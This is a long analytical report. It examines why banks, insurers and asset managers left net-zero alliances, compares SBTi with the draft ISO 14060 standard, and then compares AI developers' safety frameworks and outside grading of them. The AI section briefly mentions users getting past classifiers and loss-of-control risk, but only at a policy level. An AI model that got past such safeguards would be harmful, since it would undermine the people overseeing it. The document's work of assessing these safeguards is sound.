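| Targets for 2030 and 2050 | Required | Recommended |
| Bond and share deals | In targets from November 2025 | Not required |

The Net Zero Banking Alliance's chair said that dropping its 1.5 target reflected the slow pace of change in the real economy, according to Furness (2025), in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*. The Dutch ethical bank Triodos left the same day in protest at the weaker rules, BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements* reports.

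If strict rules had been the main problem, departures should have slowed once the guidance consisted of recommendations. Instead HSBC left in July, and UBS and Barclays also left that summer, according to TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage*. Strict rules may still have driven out the American banks, making the alliance less valuable to the remaining members. But the American banks had already been subject to the 2030 targets for more than three years, and the one new demand had not yet taken effect.

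In August 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance paused its work and asked its members to vote on whether it should end membership and only provide guidance. On 3 October it announced that they had agreed and that it would close immediately, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports.

Cost is a third possible cause. Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025), an essay drawing on interviews with more than 80 people, argues that the banks needed little pressure to leave, since fossil fuels stayed profitable and deep cuts were expensive. This may explain why banks were glad to leave, but it doesn't explain why so many left within two months, because fossil fuels had been profitable throughout.

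Share prices also give some evidence of what membership cost. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, which suggests that investors expected the promise to be expensive. When banks left, prices did not move significantly. Either investors no longer thought membership cost much, or they had expected the departures. Missed targets explain little about why banks left, because their first deadlines, in 2030, were still years away.

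Before the April vote, the campaign group BankTrack had urged the alliance to be stricter instead. BankTrack's *The NZBA’s moment of truth* argued that the alliance no longer had to tolerate weak targets to keep American members and could now lead on climate finance. The members never tried this, so nobody knows whether a smaller, stricter alliance would have survived.

### Insurers and asset managers

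The insurers' alliance broke up faster. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, another UN-backed group, promised to bring the emissions connected with the policies they sold to net zero by 2050. Munich Re quit in late March 2023, citing "material" legal risks, and Zurich and Hannover Re soon followed. On 15 May, 23 Republican attorneys general wrote to the members. Their letter questioned whether the alliance's requirements were legal and demanded information, according to Cadwalader's *Republican AGs Probe Insurers’ Participation in Industry Climate Groups*. Within days, Swiss Re, Allianz and others left, as did AXA, which had chaired the alliance. The alliance lost 12 of its 28 members between the letter and 2 June, according to Wilkes (2023), *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears*.

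Wilkes attributes the speed to the states' role as the main regulators of insurers in America. The letter also cited state laws that limit the reasons for refusing to insure someone. An insurer that ignored it risked trouble with the governments that supervise it.

UNEP said that the insurers leaving the alliance were "particularly those with significant US business", according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*. This pattern points to American law and politics. The strictness of the alliance's first target-setting rules, published in January 2023, could also have played a part, but those rules applied to every member. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the view that the antitrust claims looked weak but had a chilling effect, and S&P Global noted that federal antitrust enforcers had taken no position. A company with little to gain from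 membership may leave to avoid even a lawsuit it expects to win. UNEP closed the alliance in 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) went through a similar crisis but later resumed its work. Vanguard left in December 2022. BlackRock left in January 2025, citing confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials, according to SDG News. NZAM suspended its work that month. It also removed its commitment statement, list of signatories and their targets from its website, according to Ropes & Gray's *NZAM updates signatory requirements*. After that, outsiders could check an asset manager's target only if the manager had published it elsewhere.

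In October 2025 the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) finished a review and dropped the promise to align portfolios with net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). It also dropped the requirement for a 2030 target. Signatories now choose their own targets and report on them every year. NZAM relaunched in February 2026 with more than 250 signatories. Its *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches with Global Investor Backing* (2026) says the updated statement gives "greater clarity about dependencies and limitations".

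The looser text did not bring back the largest American firms. BlackRock and JPMorgan's asset manager stayed out, along with some thirty other American managers, and only 12 returned, according to National Sustainability News' *NZMA relaunches with less rules, less Americans*. T. Rowe Price and Wellington signed through their European and UK businesses, as Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) reports. The two firms faced the same criteria on both sides of the Atlantic, so the rules alone cannot explain why only those businesses signed. American politics and law probably explain it, though European clients also tend to ask for such commitments more often.

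### SBTi's missed deadlines

SBTi's largest loss of companies came from removing them itself. A company that announces it intends to set a target has 24 months to submit one. Until early 2023, SBTi took lapsed commitments off its list without saying so. It then began marking them "commitment removed" on its public dashboard, and in March 2024 it applied this policy to net-zero commitments.

Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies* reports that 239 of 590 companies with net-zero commitments, or 41%, had missed the deadline. They included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart, which together were worth more than $4 trillion (Trellis, *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline*, 2024). Almost 60% of the 239 still had near-term targets (edie, *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope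 3 challenges*), so most remained in the scheme.

Nothing suggests that antitrust threats played much part in these cases. About half of the companies that answered an SBTi survey named scope 3 emissions as a main obstacle to setting a net-zero target, according to an essay carried by ArcaMax. So the criteria did matter, but these companies failed to meet them rather than leaving because SBTi had raised them. A company may also blame its suppliers' emissions when its board has lost interest, and a survey cannot distinguish that excuse from a real obstacle.

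By 2025 only 17 of the 239 had obtained a validated net-zero target, and 14 had obtained a near-term one, as reported in Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*. Some of the rest may have had applications under way, since SBTi doesn't comment on those. Others had turned to less demanding schemes or to their own definitions:

- Unilever kept its goal of net zero by 2039 but said it used the IPCC's definition of net zero, which differs from SBTi's. It did not explain how it interpreted the difference.
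- Carrefour had its interim targets validated by the ACT Initiative, a method that the French government first developed. Its net-zero commitments would probably fail SBTi's test because they leave out scope 3.
- Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had also signed the Climate Pledge, which Amazon co-founded. It asks for net zero by 2040 but sets no upper limit on offsets.

Very few companies have left SBTi in protest. BSR's *1.5°C Targets* mentions around ten that left, mostly over disagreements about method, when SBTi had more than 5,000 approved targets.

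SBTi also grew quickly after the removals. Submissions of net-zero targets more than doubled in 2024 and had risen by nearly another 30% when Trellis wrote in 2025. SBTi had not yet relaxed its standard, so a demanding rule didn't stop companies from applying. But a software firm with fifty staff and a supermarket chain with two million count equally in these totals. A scheme can therefore gain a record number of members in a year when it loses companies with far larger emissions, and SBTi's growth figures do not show whether the emissions covered by new members exceeded those lost.

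### The oil companies and the ban on new fields

The oil industry is the best evidence for the simple claim. SBTi had spent about six years on a standard for oil and gas companies, with advice from a group that included some of them. A draft said that companies should not develop new oil and gas fields after submitting a climate plan, or after the end of 2027 if that came sooner, according to OE Digital's *Global Oil and Gas Emissions Standard Hits Hurdle as Oil Majors Withdraw*. Shell, the Norwegian producer Aker BP and the Canadian pipeline company Enbridge left the advisory group. The withdrawals began in late 2024, after the companies had learned of the rule, according to *Energy Firms Retreat From Global Net Zero Standard Setter* (White, 2025).

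The three companies, none of them American, complained of limited influence and disagreed with the content of the draft standard, according to EHN's *Shell's exit halts effort to set global oil and gas emissions standard*. Complying would also have been expensive, since a ban on new fields would have made Shell's planned growth in liquefied natural gas difficult. The strictness of the standard and the cost of complying are therefore almost the same explanation for why the companies left.

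SBTi then paused the standard. It said the only reason was the "significant, resource-intensive development" still needed, and denied any link to the departures, according to Business Recorder's *Global oil and gas emissions standard put on pause*. The remaining work and the departures could both have contributed, since a standard is harder to finish after the companies that know the industry have left. The companies gave up no validated targets by leaving, because SBTi had never had a method for validating their targets.

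### What the leavers did with their targets and lending

At first, banks that left the NZBA said little against climate targets. Of the six largest American banks, only Wells Fargo had dropped its 2030 and 2050 goals by March 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Banks retreated further after the alliance closed. Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, judges that 12 of 15 large North American banks now have no meaningful commitments on fossil fuels. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs no longer rule out financing certain coal and Arctic projects, and instead review them case by case.

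TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, from the London School of Economics, assessed 36 large banks and found that they had lowered their climate ambition overall over three years. None set a new 2030 target in 2026. Target-setting for particular industries peaked in 2022 and 2023, before Goldman Sachs left, so the departures cannot have started the decline, though they may have sped it up.

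The effect on lending is harder to see. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual count by campaign groups, adds up the loans each bank makes to fossil fuel companies and the bonds and shares it helps them sell:

| Banks | Relation to the NZBA | 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest American banks | Left December 2024 to January 2025 | 229.5 | +22.0 (+10%) |
| Royal Bank of Canada, TD, Scotiabank, BMO, CIBC | Left January 2025 | 132.1 | −4.5 (−3%) |
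| HSBC | Left July 2025 | 13.7 | +2.2 (+16%) |
| Barclays | Left summer 2025 | 36.0 | −1.9 (−5%) |
| Truist, PNC, US Bancorp | Never members | 49.1 | +8.0 (+16%) |

*Fossil fuel financing in billions of dollars.*

Some of the banks that left increased their financing and others cut it, and the three American banks that never joined increased theirs faster than the six that left. Much of the American increase therefore probably came from borrowers' demand. Three companies that move or export oil and gas, Venture Global, Enbridge and Energy Transfer, raised $77 billion from banks in 2025. One year is also a short time to judge by, because bankers negotiate many deals months ahead.

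*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, 2024) suggests that joining such schemes had not changed lending much either. It used records of bank lending in 19 European countries. Banks with a climate commitment lent less to the industries they had targeted for cuts, but so did other banks, and the two groups did not differ in how their lending or interest rates changed. The banks that joined also tended to be the largest and the most exposed to polluting industries, so simply comparing members with non-members would have been misleading.

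*Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) examines loans made jointly by several banks, using 59 banking groups that accounted for nearly 40% of such lending worldwide between 2015 and 2022. On average, the banks moved away from high-emission industries, with no robust difference between those that had signed a climate commitment and those that had not. The study mainly covers three older schemes, which ask for disclosure or set broad principles, and it compares industries, so it would miss a bank that switched from a high-emission steelmaker to a cleaner one. Still, if joining made little difference to lending, there is no strong reason to expect leaving to make much, and the clearer loss when banks leave is of published targets.

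### A high bar or a low one

The organisers of a voluntary scheme have to choose how much to ask of its members. Suppose ten companies emit 100 million tonnes a year, with 91 million coming from one company and 1 million from each of the others. A strict scheme requires members to cut an extra 5% of their emissions in a year, beyond what they would have cut anyway. The nine small companies join, the large one refuses, and the scheme saves 450,000 tonnes. A looser scheme requires an extra 0.5%, all ten join, and it saves 500,000 tonnes. If a third scheme required only the cuts that companies had already planned, its organisers could advertise that it covered the whole industry even though it saved nothing.

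The looser scheme does slightly better than the strict one here, so a low bar is not always a mistake. But that result depends on the size of the extra cut, which the organisers cannot observe and which the research on banks suggests can be close to zero. Outsiders can also see that the largest polluter is missing from a strict scheme, whereas they learn nothing from membership of the third scheme.

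A weak scheme can do harm if it takes the place of a law. Truzaar Dordi, a climate finance researcher at the University of York, told Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) that banks routinely pointed to their NZBA membership when regulators or shareholders pressed them. He thinks the alliance's real purpose was to create an illusion of action and delay regulation. That is a strong claim about motives, and some members, such as Triodos, plainly wanted more than that. But membership could delay regulation even without bad motives, since an understaffed regulator may accept it as enough.

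Alliances of competitors have more difficulty adopting strict rules than SBTi does. Their members vote on the rules, so the banks that a strict rule would burden can vote it down. A more binding shared rule also looks more like an agreement between competitors, which is what the attorneys general attacked. When the NZBA changed "shall" to "recommended", it weakened its requirements and probably reduced its members' legal risk too, so strict criteria and antitrust threats are not fully separate causes of departures. A company that applies to SBTi makes a promise without agreeing anything with its competitors, which gives weaker grounds for an antitrust case.

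Some checks don't depend on alliance membership. European banks had the highest scores in the TPI Centre's assessment, partly because EU rules make them disclose the emissions they finance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges*. The banks still had to disclose those emissions after the NZBA closed.

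## The draft ISO standard for net-zero organizations

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one from each of more than 170 countries, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. Companies aren't members, so they can't leave ISO as they left the climate alliances. To follow an ISO standard, a company only needs the text.

Each national body sets up a committee of people from industry, government, universities and campaign groups, which decides the country's position and nominates experts to an international working group. The experts redraft the standard until they reach consensus, which ISO's guide to the net-zero consultation describes as broad agreement that reflects different perspectives. The national bodies then vote, and all votes count equally. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the responsible committee are in favour and no more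 than a quarter of all votes are against.

The net-zero standard began as ISO's 2022 Net Zero Guidelines, a workshop agreement, which is a quicker kind of document that countries don't vote on. More than 150 stakeholders, including Amazon, Google, McDonald's and Meta, helped shape the guidelines, according to Trellis' *ISO's new net-zero standard is here*. The guidelines were only advice, and ISO wanted a text that a verifier could check a company against. A working group led by BSI and ICONTEC, Colombia's standards body, held 15 meetings over two years and dealt with almost 5,000 comments on three earlier drafts. On 17 June 2026 ISO (2026) opened the next draft, ISO 14060, to public comment, and countries had until 9 September to vote.

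ISO hoped for consensus by September but told Trellis that the timing was hard to predict because members have to address every comment. By late November it did not seem to have announced the result or a publication date, so any of the rules below could still change.

### A carbon budget for each company

Under the draft, a company sets separate targets for each scope. The first falls due within five years and later ones at most ten years apart, on the way to net zero. For scope 1 it also needs a budget, a limit on everything it emits from its base year until net zero. An annex offers one way to calculate what is left of it:

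*remaining budget = emissions in 2020 × budget factor − emissions since 2020*

The factor is a sector's total emissions up to its net-zero year, divided by its emissions in 2020. ISO takes the 2050 figures from the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario and stretches them for countries with later net-zero dates:

| Sector | Net zero by 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | 10.2 | 13.2 | 16.3 |
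| Industry | 18.1 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Aviation | 27.5 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| All sectors | 14.4 | 18.7 | 23.3 |

Suppose the boiler maker's furnace emitted 60,000 tonnes a year from 2020 to 2026. In a country with a 2050 net-zero date, its budget would be about 1.09 million tonnes. It would already have used 420,000, leaving 666,000 from 2027 onwards. SBTi's straight line from 2026 would allow it 765,000 tonnes over the same years, 15% more. If the company planned to replace the furnace in one go, it would have to do so during 2036 under the budget, or during 2038 under SBTi's line. SBTi dropped a similar budget method from its own draft.

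The same factory in a country with a 2070 date would get about 1.77 million tonnes. If a country has set no date, the annex assigns one based on income, from 2050 for rich countries to 2070 for poorer ones. The later dates partly answer the complaint that equal percentages are unfair to an Indian steelmaker, but they don't help the scrap mill, because the formula still gives the biggest budgets to the companies that polluted most in 2020. A company may also use any other method published in a peer-reviewed journal as long as it explains its choice, so it can look for the most generous one.

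If every country kept to these dates, the world would emit roughly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, which ISO equates with an even chance of warming peaking at about 1.6°C. About 350 billion tonnes of that remained at the start of 2026. On newer estimates of the carbon budget, this remainder corresponds to peak warming of slightly more than 1.6°C, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's stated aim of 1.5°C with "low or no overshoot".

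The long-term target has to cover all scope 3 emissions, but interim targets only have to cover "significant" ones. Significance depends mainly on the size of a source and the company's influence over it. The company chooses the thresholds, which leaves more room for argument than SBTi's 5% rule. The boiler maker could argue that it has little influence over how long households run their boilers. Unless another test applied, such as a risk to the business, it could then leave 98% of its emissions out of its interim targets. It would have to publish the share it left out and set another goal for those emissions, perhaps a share of heat pumps in its sales.

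### What remains at net zero

The chosen pathway also gives a first estimate of a company's residual emissions. In the International Energy Agency's scenario, industry still emits about 6% of its 2020 level in 2050. That would be 3,700 tonnes for the boiler maker, but its replacement furnace would emit 6,000. A company that expects to exceed its pathway's figure must publish an analysis of why it can't emit less.

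A company can call a cut infeasible for technical or economic reasons. To give a technical reason, it surveys the solutions available at scale and compares their cost with the cost of durably removing the carbon dioxide from the air. The boiler maker could probably do this if cutting its last 2,300 tonnes cost far more than removing them. To give an economic reason, a company has to show that it lacks the money. ISO's example of evidence is an income statement with losses. That is a fairly strict test for a profitable company, although the company writes the analysis itself.

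At net zero, the company balances its remaining emissions with removals that should last at least 100 years, or with shorter-lived removals backed by something like insurance. The company's milestones for removals must start within five years after it sets its targets. Companies may also buy carbon credits as an extra contribution to the global effort, or as one way to address a missed target.

### The four claims

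A company that follows the standard can make one of four claims, and the draft fixes the shortest wording for each:

| Claim | Shortest wording | What the company needs first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration | "commits to set a net zero target" | No earlier net-zero or carbon-neutral goal | 2 years, plus 1 if it shows progress |
| Transition plan | "committed to implementing a net zero aligned transition plan" | An emissions inventory, targets and a public plan | 5 years, plus up to 3 with remedial action |
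| Progress | "on a net zero aligned pathway" | First interim targets met | 5 years, renewable, plus up to 3 with remedial action |
| Achievement | "achieved net zero" | Only residual emissions, balanced by removals | Shown every year, with up to 3 years to recover |

The thousands of companies that already have a net-zero target cannot make the aspiration claim. They must write a plan before they can claim anything, which stops them from getting credit twice for the same promise.

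A company that makes the aspiration claim promises to publish a transition plan within two years. The plan must set out dated actions, the money and staff to carry them out, and the outside factors it depends on. The company must update it at least every five years, and may withhold confidential details if the published version is still credible. Under the draft, a company that never produces a plan must withdraw its claim from all its public communications, whereas most national plan laws let a company explain why it has none. A company must also withdraw the claim if it strays well off its pathway and has not published the reasons within 30 months of making the claim.

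### After a missed target

A company that misses an interim target can keep its claim if it has cut its emissions in every scope since the last target date and has financed climate projects to address the excess. It must also have carried out its transition plan, or show that something outside its control made this impossible. The size of the miss then matters:

- If the company exceeded its interim scope 1 budget, it has to show that it can still stay within the total budget and publish a plan for doing so.
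- If its scope 2 or 3 emissions are no more than 25% above the target, it gets an adjustment period of up to three years and must mention this wherever it makes the claim.
- If it missed by more than that, it loses the claim. It has 12 months to write a binding catch-up plan and up to three years to get back on its pathway.

No company can have more than two of these periods, or two in a row. SBTi's best-efforts rule has no such limit so far.

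The 25% limit is much looser than it looks because ISO measures the overshoot against the emissions target, not the promised cut. In the draft's example, a company aims to cut its scope 3 emissions from 150 million tonnes to 120 million but only gets down to 142 million. It keeps its claim because it is 18% over its target, although it has delivered only 27% of the promised cut. A company that promises a cut of 20% or less can exceed the limit only if its emissions rise above their starting level. The boiler maker, which has a 19% target for emissions from the boilers it sells, could therefore cut those emissions by a single tonne and keep its claim, provided it had carried out its plan.

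The payment can also be small. The company only has to address the excess in the target year, not in earlier years, and it can do this by charging itself a fee per tonne, at a rate it sets and justifies. In the example, excess scope 3 emissions are 22 million tonnes. The fee would be $1.76 billion at SBTi's price of $80 a tonne, and $110 million at $5.

The rule that emissions must have fallen in every scope could be harsh on a company like the boiler maker. If the grid operator delayed the company's electric furnace until 2033, the old furnace would still emit 60,000 tonnes in 2031. The company could lose its claim even though it would still be able to stay within its total budget once the new furnace was running.

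The draft includes a timeline for an imaginary company that has never had a net-zero target:

- In 2027 it makes the aspiration claim and starts work on a target for 2050.
- In 2029 it makes the transition plan claim, but it needs two extra years to meet its first interim target.
- In 2036 it makes the progress claim, and it meets its second target.
- In 2041 it renews the progress claim. It then misses its third target and enters an adjustment period of two years, its second.
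- In 2048 it is back on its pathway.
- In 2050 it claims to have achieved net zero, and it has to show this every year from then on.

The dates imply that the company missed two of its three targets, those for 2034 and 2046. It could still make one of the four claims every year from 2027 to 2050, though for four of those years it would have to add that it was behind.

### Who does the checking

Under clause 15 of the draft, someone must validate or verify every claim, but the company chooses whether its own staff, a business partner or an independent body does this. ISO announced the draft as the world's first "independently verifiable" international standard of its kind, which is accurate only in the sense that a company could ask an independent body to do the checking. Trellis wrongly reported that companies would need independent verification.

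According to ISO's guide, its rules for writing standards don't allow a standard to require a particular form of checking, though governments can add that requirement when they refer to the standard in a law. The rule makes sense for screw threads, because a customer can measure the screw. The boiler maker's customers can't recalculate its carbon budget. If it checked its own claim, they would have to trust a company that also chose its own scope 3 thresholds and wrote its own feasibility analysis. Staff who check their employer's claim must follow a recognised method, usually ISO 14064-3, but they still work for the company.

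A company that advertises a future climate goal to consumers in the EU needs an independent expert regardless of what clause 15 allows, so the clause matters most outside the EU and in dealings between businesses.

Independent checkers must also meet standards for checking bodies, chiefly ISO/IEC 17029 and ISO 14065, which cover matters such as competence and impartiality. In most countries, a national accreditation organization assesses whether they do. The draft doesn't require accreditation, but a buyer or regulator could ask for it. This arrangement has an advantage over SBTi's because the organization that approves the checkers doesn't also write the criteria.

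### ISO and SBTi compared

| | Draft ISO 14060 | SBTi Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the text | National standards bodies, with one vote each | SBTi's board, on the advice of its technical bodies |
| Who checks a company | The company, a business partner or an independent body | A body that SBTi recognizes |
| Who approves the checkers | National accreditation organizations, for accredited bodies | SBTi |
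| Price of the text | ISO normally sells its standards | Free |
| Price of a check | Set by the checker; no outside fee if staff do it | $9,500 for one type of target in 2024 |
| Public list of companies | None in the draft | SBTi's dashboard |
| Oil and gas producers | Can use it | Mostly can't get targets validated |

ISO sells its standards, which seems inconsistent with its own draft's instruction that companies use only pathways whose assumptions anyone can read for free. The lack of a public list of companies' claims is a bigger drawback. A researcher repeating the study of targets that fell due in 2020 would have to search company reports one by one to find the claims, and a company could quietly withdraw its claim.

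Organizations of any size or sector can use the standard, according to Noelia Garcia Nebra, ISO's head of sustainability. An oil company that SBTi would turn away could therefore claim to be on a net-zero pathway, but it would need a long-term target for its customers' emissions and another for moving away from fossil fuels.

ISO standards are also used much more widely than SBTi's. More than 670,000 organizations use ISO 14001, a standard for managing environmental impacts, according to ISO (2026), while SBTi has validated the targets of about 11,000 companies. Governments find ISO standards easy to use in laws and contracts because their own standards bodies voted on them, and the draft's cover page includes a warning that national regulations may one day refer to it. A city buying boilers could require bidders to have had their progress claims checked by an accredited body.

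It's harder to say what that reach achieves. ISO cites preliminary research covering 83 countries, in which a 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in emissions per unit of GDP. The certificates may not have caused the fall, since a country that modernises its industry is likely to gain certificates and cut its emissions per unit of GDP at the same time.

### Whether consensus lowers the bar

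A standard that has to satisfy oil exporters, oil importers and the companies on their national committees may end up requiring only what nobody strongly opposes. ISO replies that countries are more likely to accept a standard they helped write, and that hundreds of experts from every region took part in this one. That is a good reason to expect countries to adopt the standard, but it is little evidence of how strict the standard will be.

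ISO states that the draft supports the aims of the UN expert group, so the group's 2022 recommendations offer a rough test of it. The draft makes some of them firm requirements. Carbon credits don't count towards interim targets, and a company that lobbies on climate policy must work to align its lobbying with the Paris Agreement. Other recommendations are weaker in the draft. The group wanted independent third parties to verify emissions cuts, but clause 15 leaves this to the company. It wanted companies to publish their trade association memberships, which the draft only recommends. It also wanted companies to show how executives' pay depends on climate targets, but under the draft, management only has to consider such incentives.

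Bargaining does not explain all of this, since ISO's neutrality rule would have prevented compulsory independent checks anyway. Consensus also did not always produce the softer rule. The draft's scope 1 budget counts emissions since 2020, while SBTi, which has no national delegations to satisfy, chose a recent base year that leaves them out.

### The GHG Protocol and SBTi

A company's carbon budget depends on how it counts its emissions. The draft lets companies use either ISO's own accounting standard, ISO 14064-1, or the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which most large companies use. The two organizations agreed in September 2025 to combine their rules, and in July 2026 they agreed on a single corporate standard, according to Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards*. One part will cover a company's physical emissions and the other its certificates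 and similar instruments. The organizations plan to consult on a full draft of the combined standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it at the end of 2028. If ISO 14060 appears before then, the first companies to use it will calculate their budgets under accounting rules that are about to change, and may have to recalculate them.

ISO has no comparable plan to merge its net-zero standard with SBTi's. The draft refers readers to SBTi's guidance on supplier targets and on paying for climate action outside a company's own value chain, and it mentions SBTi's standard for financial institutions. SBTi published Version 2.0 in the same month as the draft, and the two use different base years and different rules for missed targets. In November 2026, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, said in Sustainability Online's *Sergio Mujica, ISO, on the role of standards in driving commitments*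 (2026) that the solutions of ISO, the GHG Protocol and others were "not necessarily fully interoperable or compatible". The boiler maker could follow both net-zero standards, but if it cut emissions along a straight line validated by SBTi, it would exceed its ISO budget by 99,000 tonnes by 2050.

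## How the adequacy of AI safety frameworks is judged

ISO and SBTi would give the boiler maker different allowances, but both work from estimates of how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the severe risks that AI safety frameworks address. Each developer therefore decides how strict its own framework should be, and outsiders have to judge it by some other standard.

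### One promise from each of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), or stronger ones. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content) and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

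Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy. The board of directors approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic describes as external. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards were good enough.

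In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time and narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. The company reasoned that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

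Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient for release, and the company's leadership decides. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, if a model has reached one of the thresholds, an internal governance body has to accept the company's argument that the model is safe before general release. All three developers wrote their own thresholds and decide whether their own safeguards are sufficient. The boiler maker's board also chose its own 20% figure, but an SBTi reviewer could reject it.

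### What outside graders measure

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The graders also worked out what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

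| Area | What the graders looked for | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance and monitored afterwards | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Ways of finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
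| All areas | | 18% | 54% |

All twelve developers scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet listed. They typically responded to the risk of losing control of an AI system by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

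The graders took their standard from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which combines practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer ones from AI. Siméon Campos is also a co-author of the grading study, so the graders were partly applying their own proposal. But they published a score, a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can identify the specific scores they disagree with.

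Stelling and colleagues state that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a score of 18% does not mean that a framework removes 18% of the risk. A developer that announced it would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe each year would presumably gain marks for stating a measurable limit. The study also graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

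The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. The edition Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators in six areas of company practice, so a company's grade can rise without any change to its framework. Neither set of graders has an equivalent of the emissions pathway that NewClimate Institute uses to judge whether a company's 2030 target is too high. They judge developers against other industries, each other and expert opinion.

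Those comparisons are still useful because the gap between 18% and 54% shows how much each developer could improve by adopting promises that a competitor has already made, and that it can therefore hardly call impractical. But a developer can ignore a low grade, whereas a company that fails SBTi's test can't use the label.

### The three parts of a carbon budget

Outsiders can judge a company's target against a carbon budget because they have a shared unit, a total that scientists can estimate, and a rule for dividing that total among companies, although people dispute the rule. For AI, all three are missing or incomplete.

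Net-zero targets are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne from a boiler maker causes the same warming as a tonne from a steelworks. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) explains are a proxy for risk. Each developer writes its own thresholds, and critics have pointed out that readers could reasonably disagree about the meaning of phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used in its original framework.

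Even within one company, the measure can change. Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one (Anthropic 2026). In April the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how productive researchers are. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed steady, even if AI tools were the only thing preventing a slowdown. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Carbon accountants disagree about which emissions a company should count, but they agree on the unit of measurement, the tonne.

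Computing power is easier to measure. Until the rewrite, Anthropic used it, adjusted for improvements in training methods, to decide when a model needed fresh testing, and a fourfold increase was one of the triggers. But such an increase showed only that a model had probably become more capable, not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

Pistillo proposes that ISO, the US standards agency NIST or a similar body draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Developers could then test for the same skills and report comparable results. This would bring them much closer to a common measure of ability, though it would still not measure harm. Two models with identical results could pose very different risks if one company screened its users' requests and the other let anyone download the weights.

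Governments chose the temperature limits, and scientists could work out how many tonnes of emissions each one allows because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. Bengio and colleagues noted that the AI field has no clear method for setting a limit or for linking it to what a model can do.

Biology shows how hard it is to measure the risk from an AI model. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because someone who knows the theory may still fail in the laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. A regulator may therefore learn little about this year's model from a trial of last year's, whereas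 a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 still counts against today's carbon budget.

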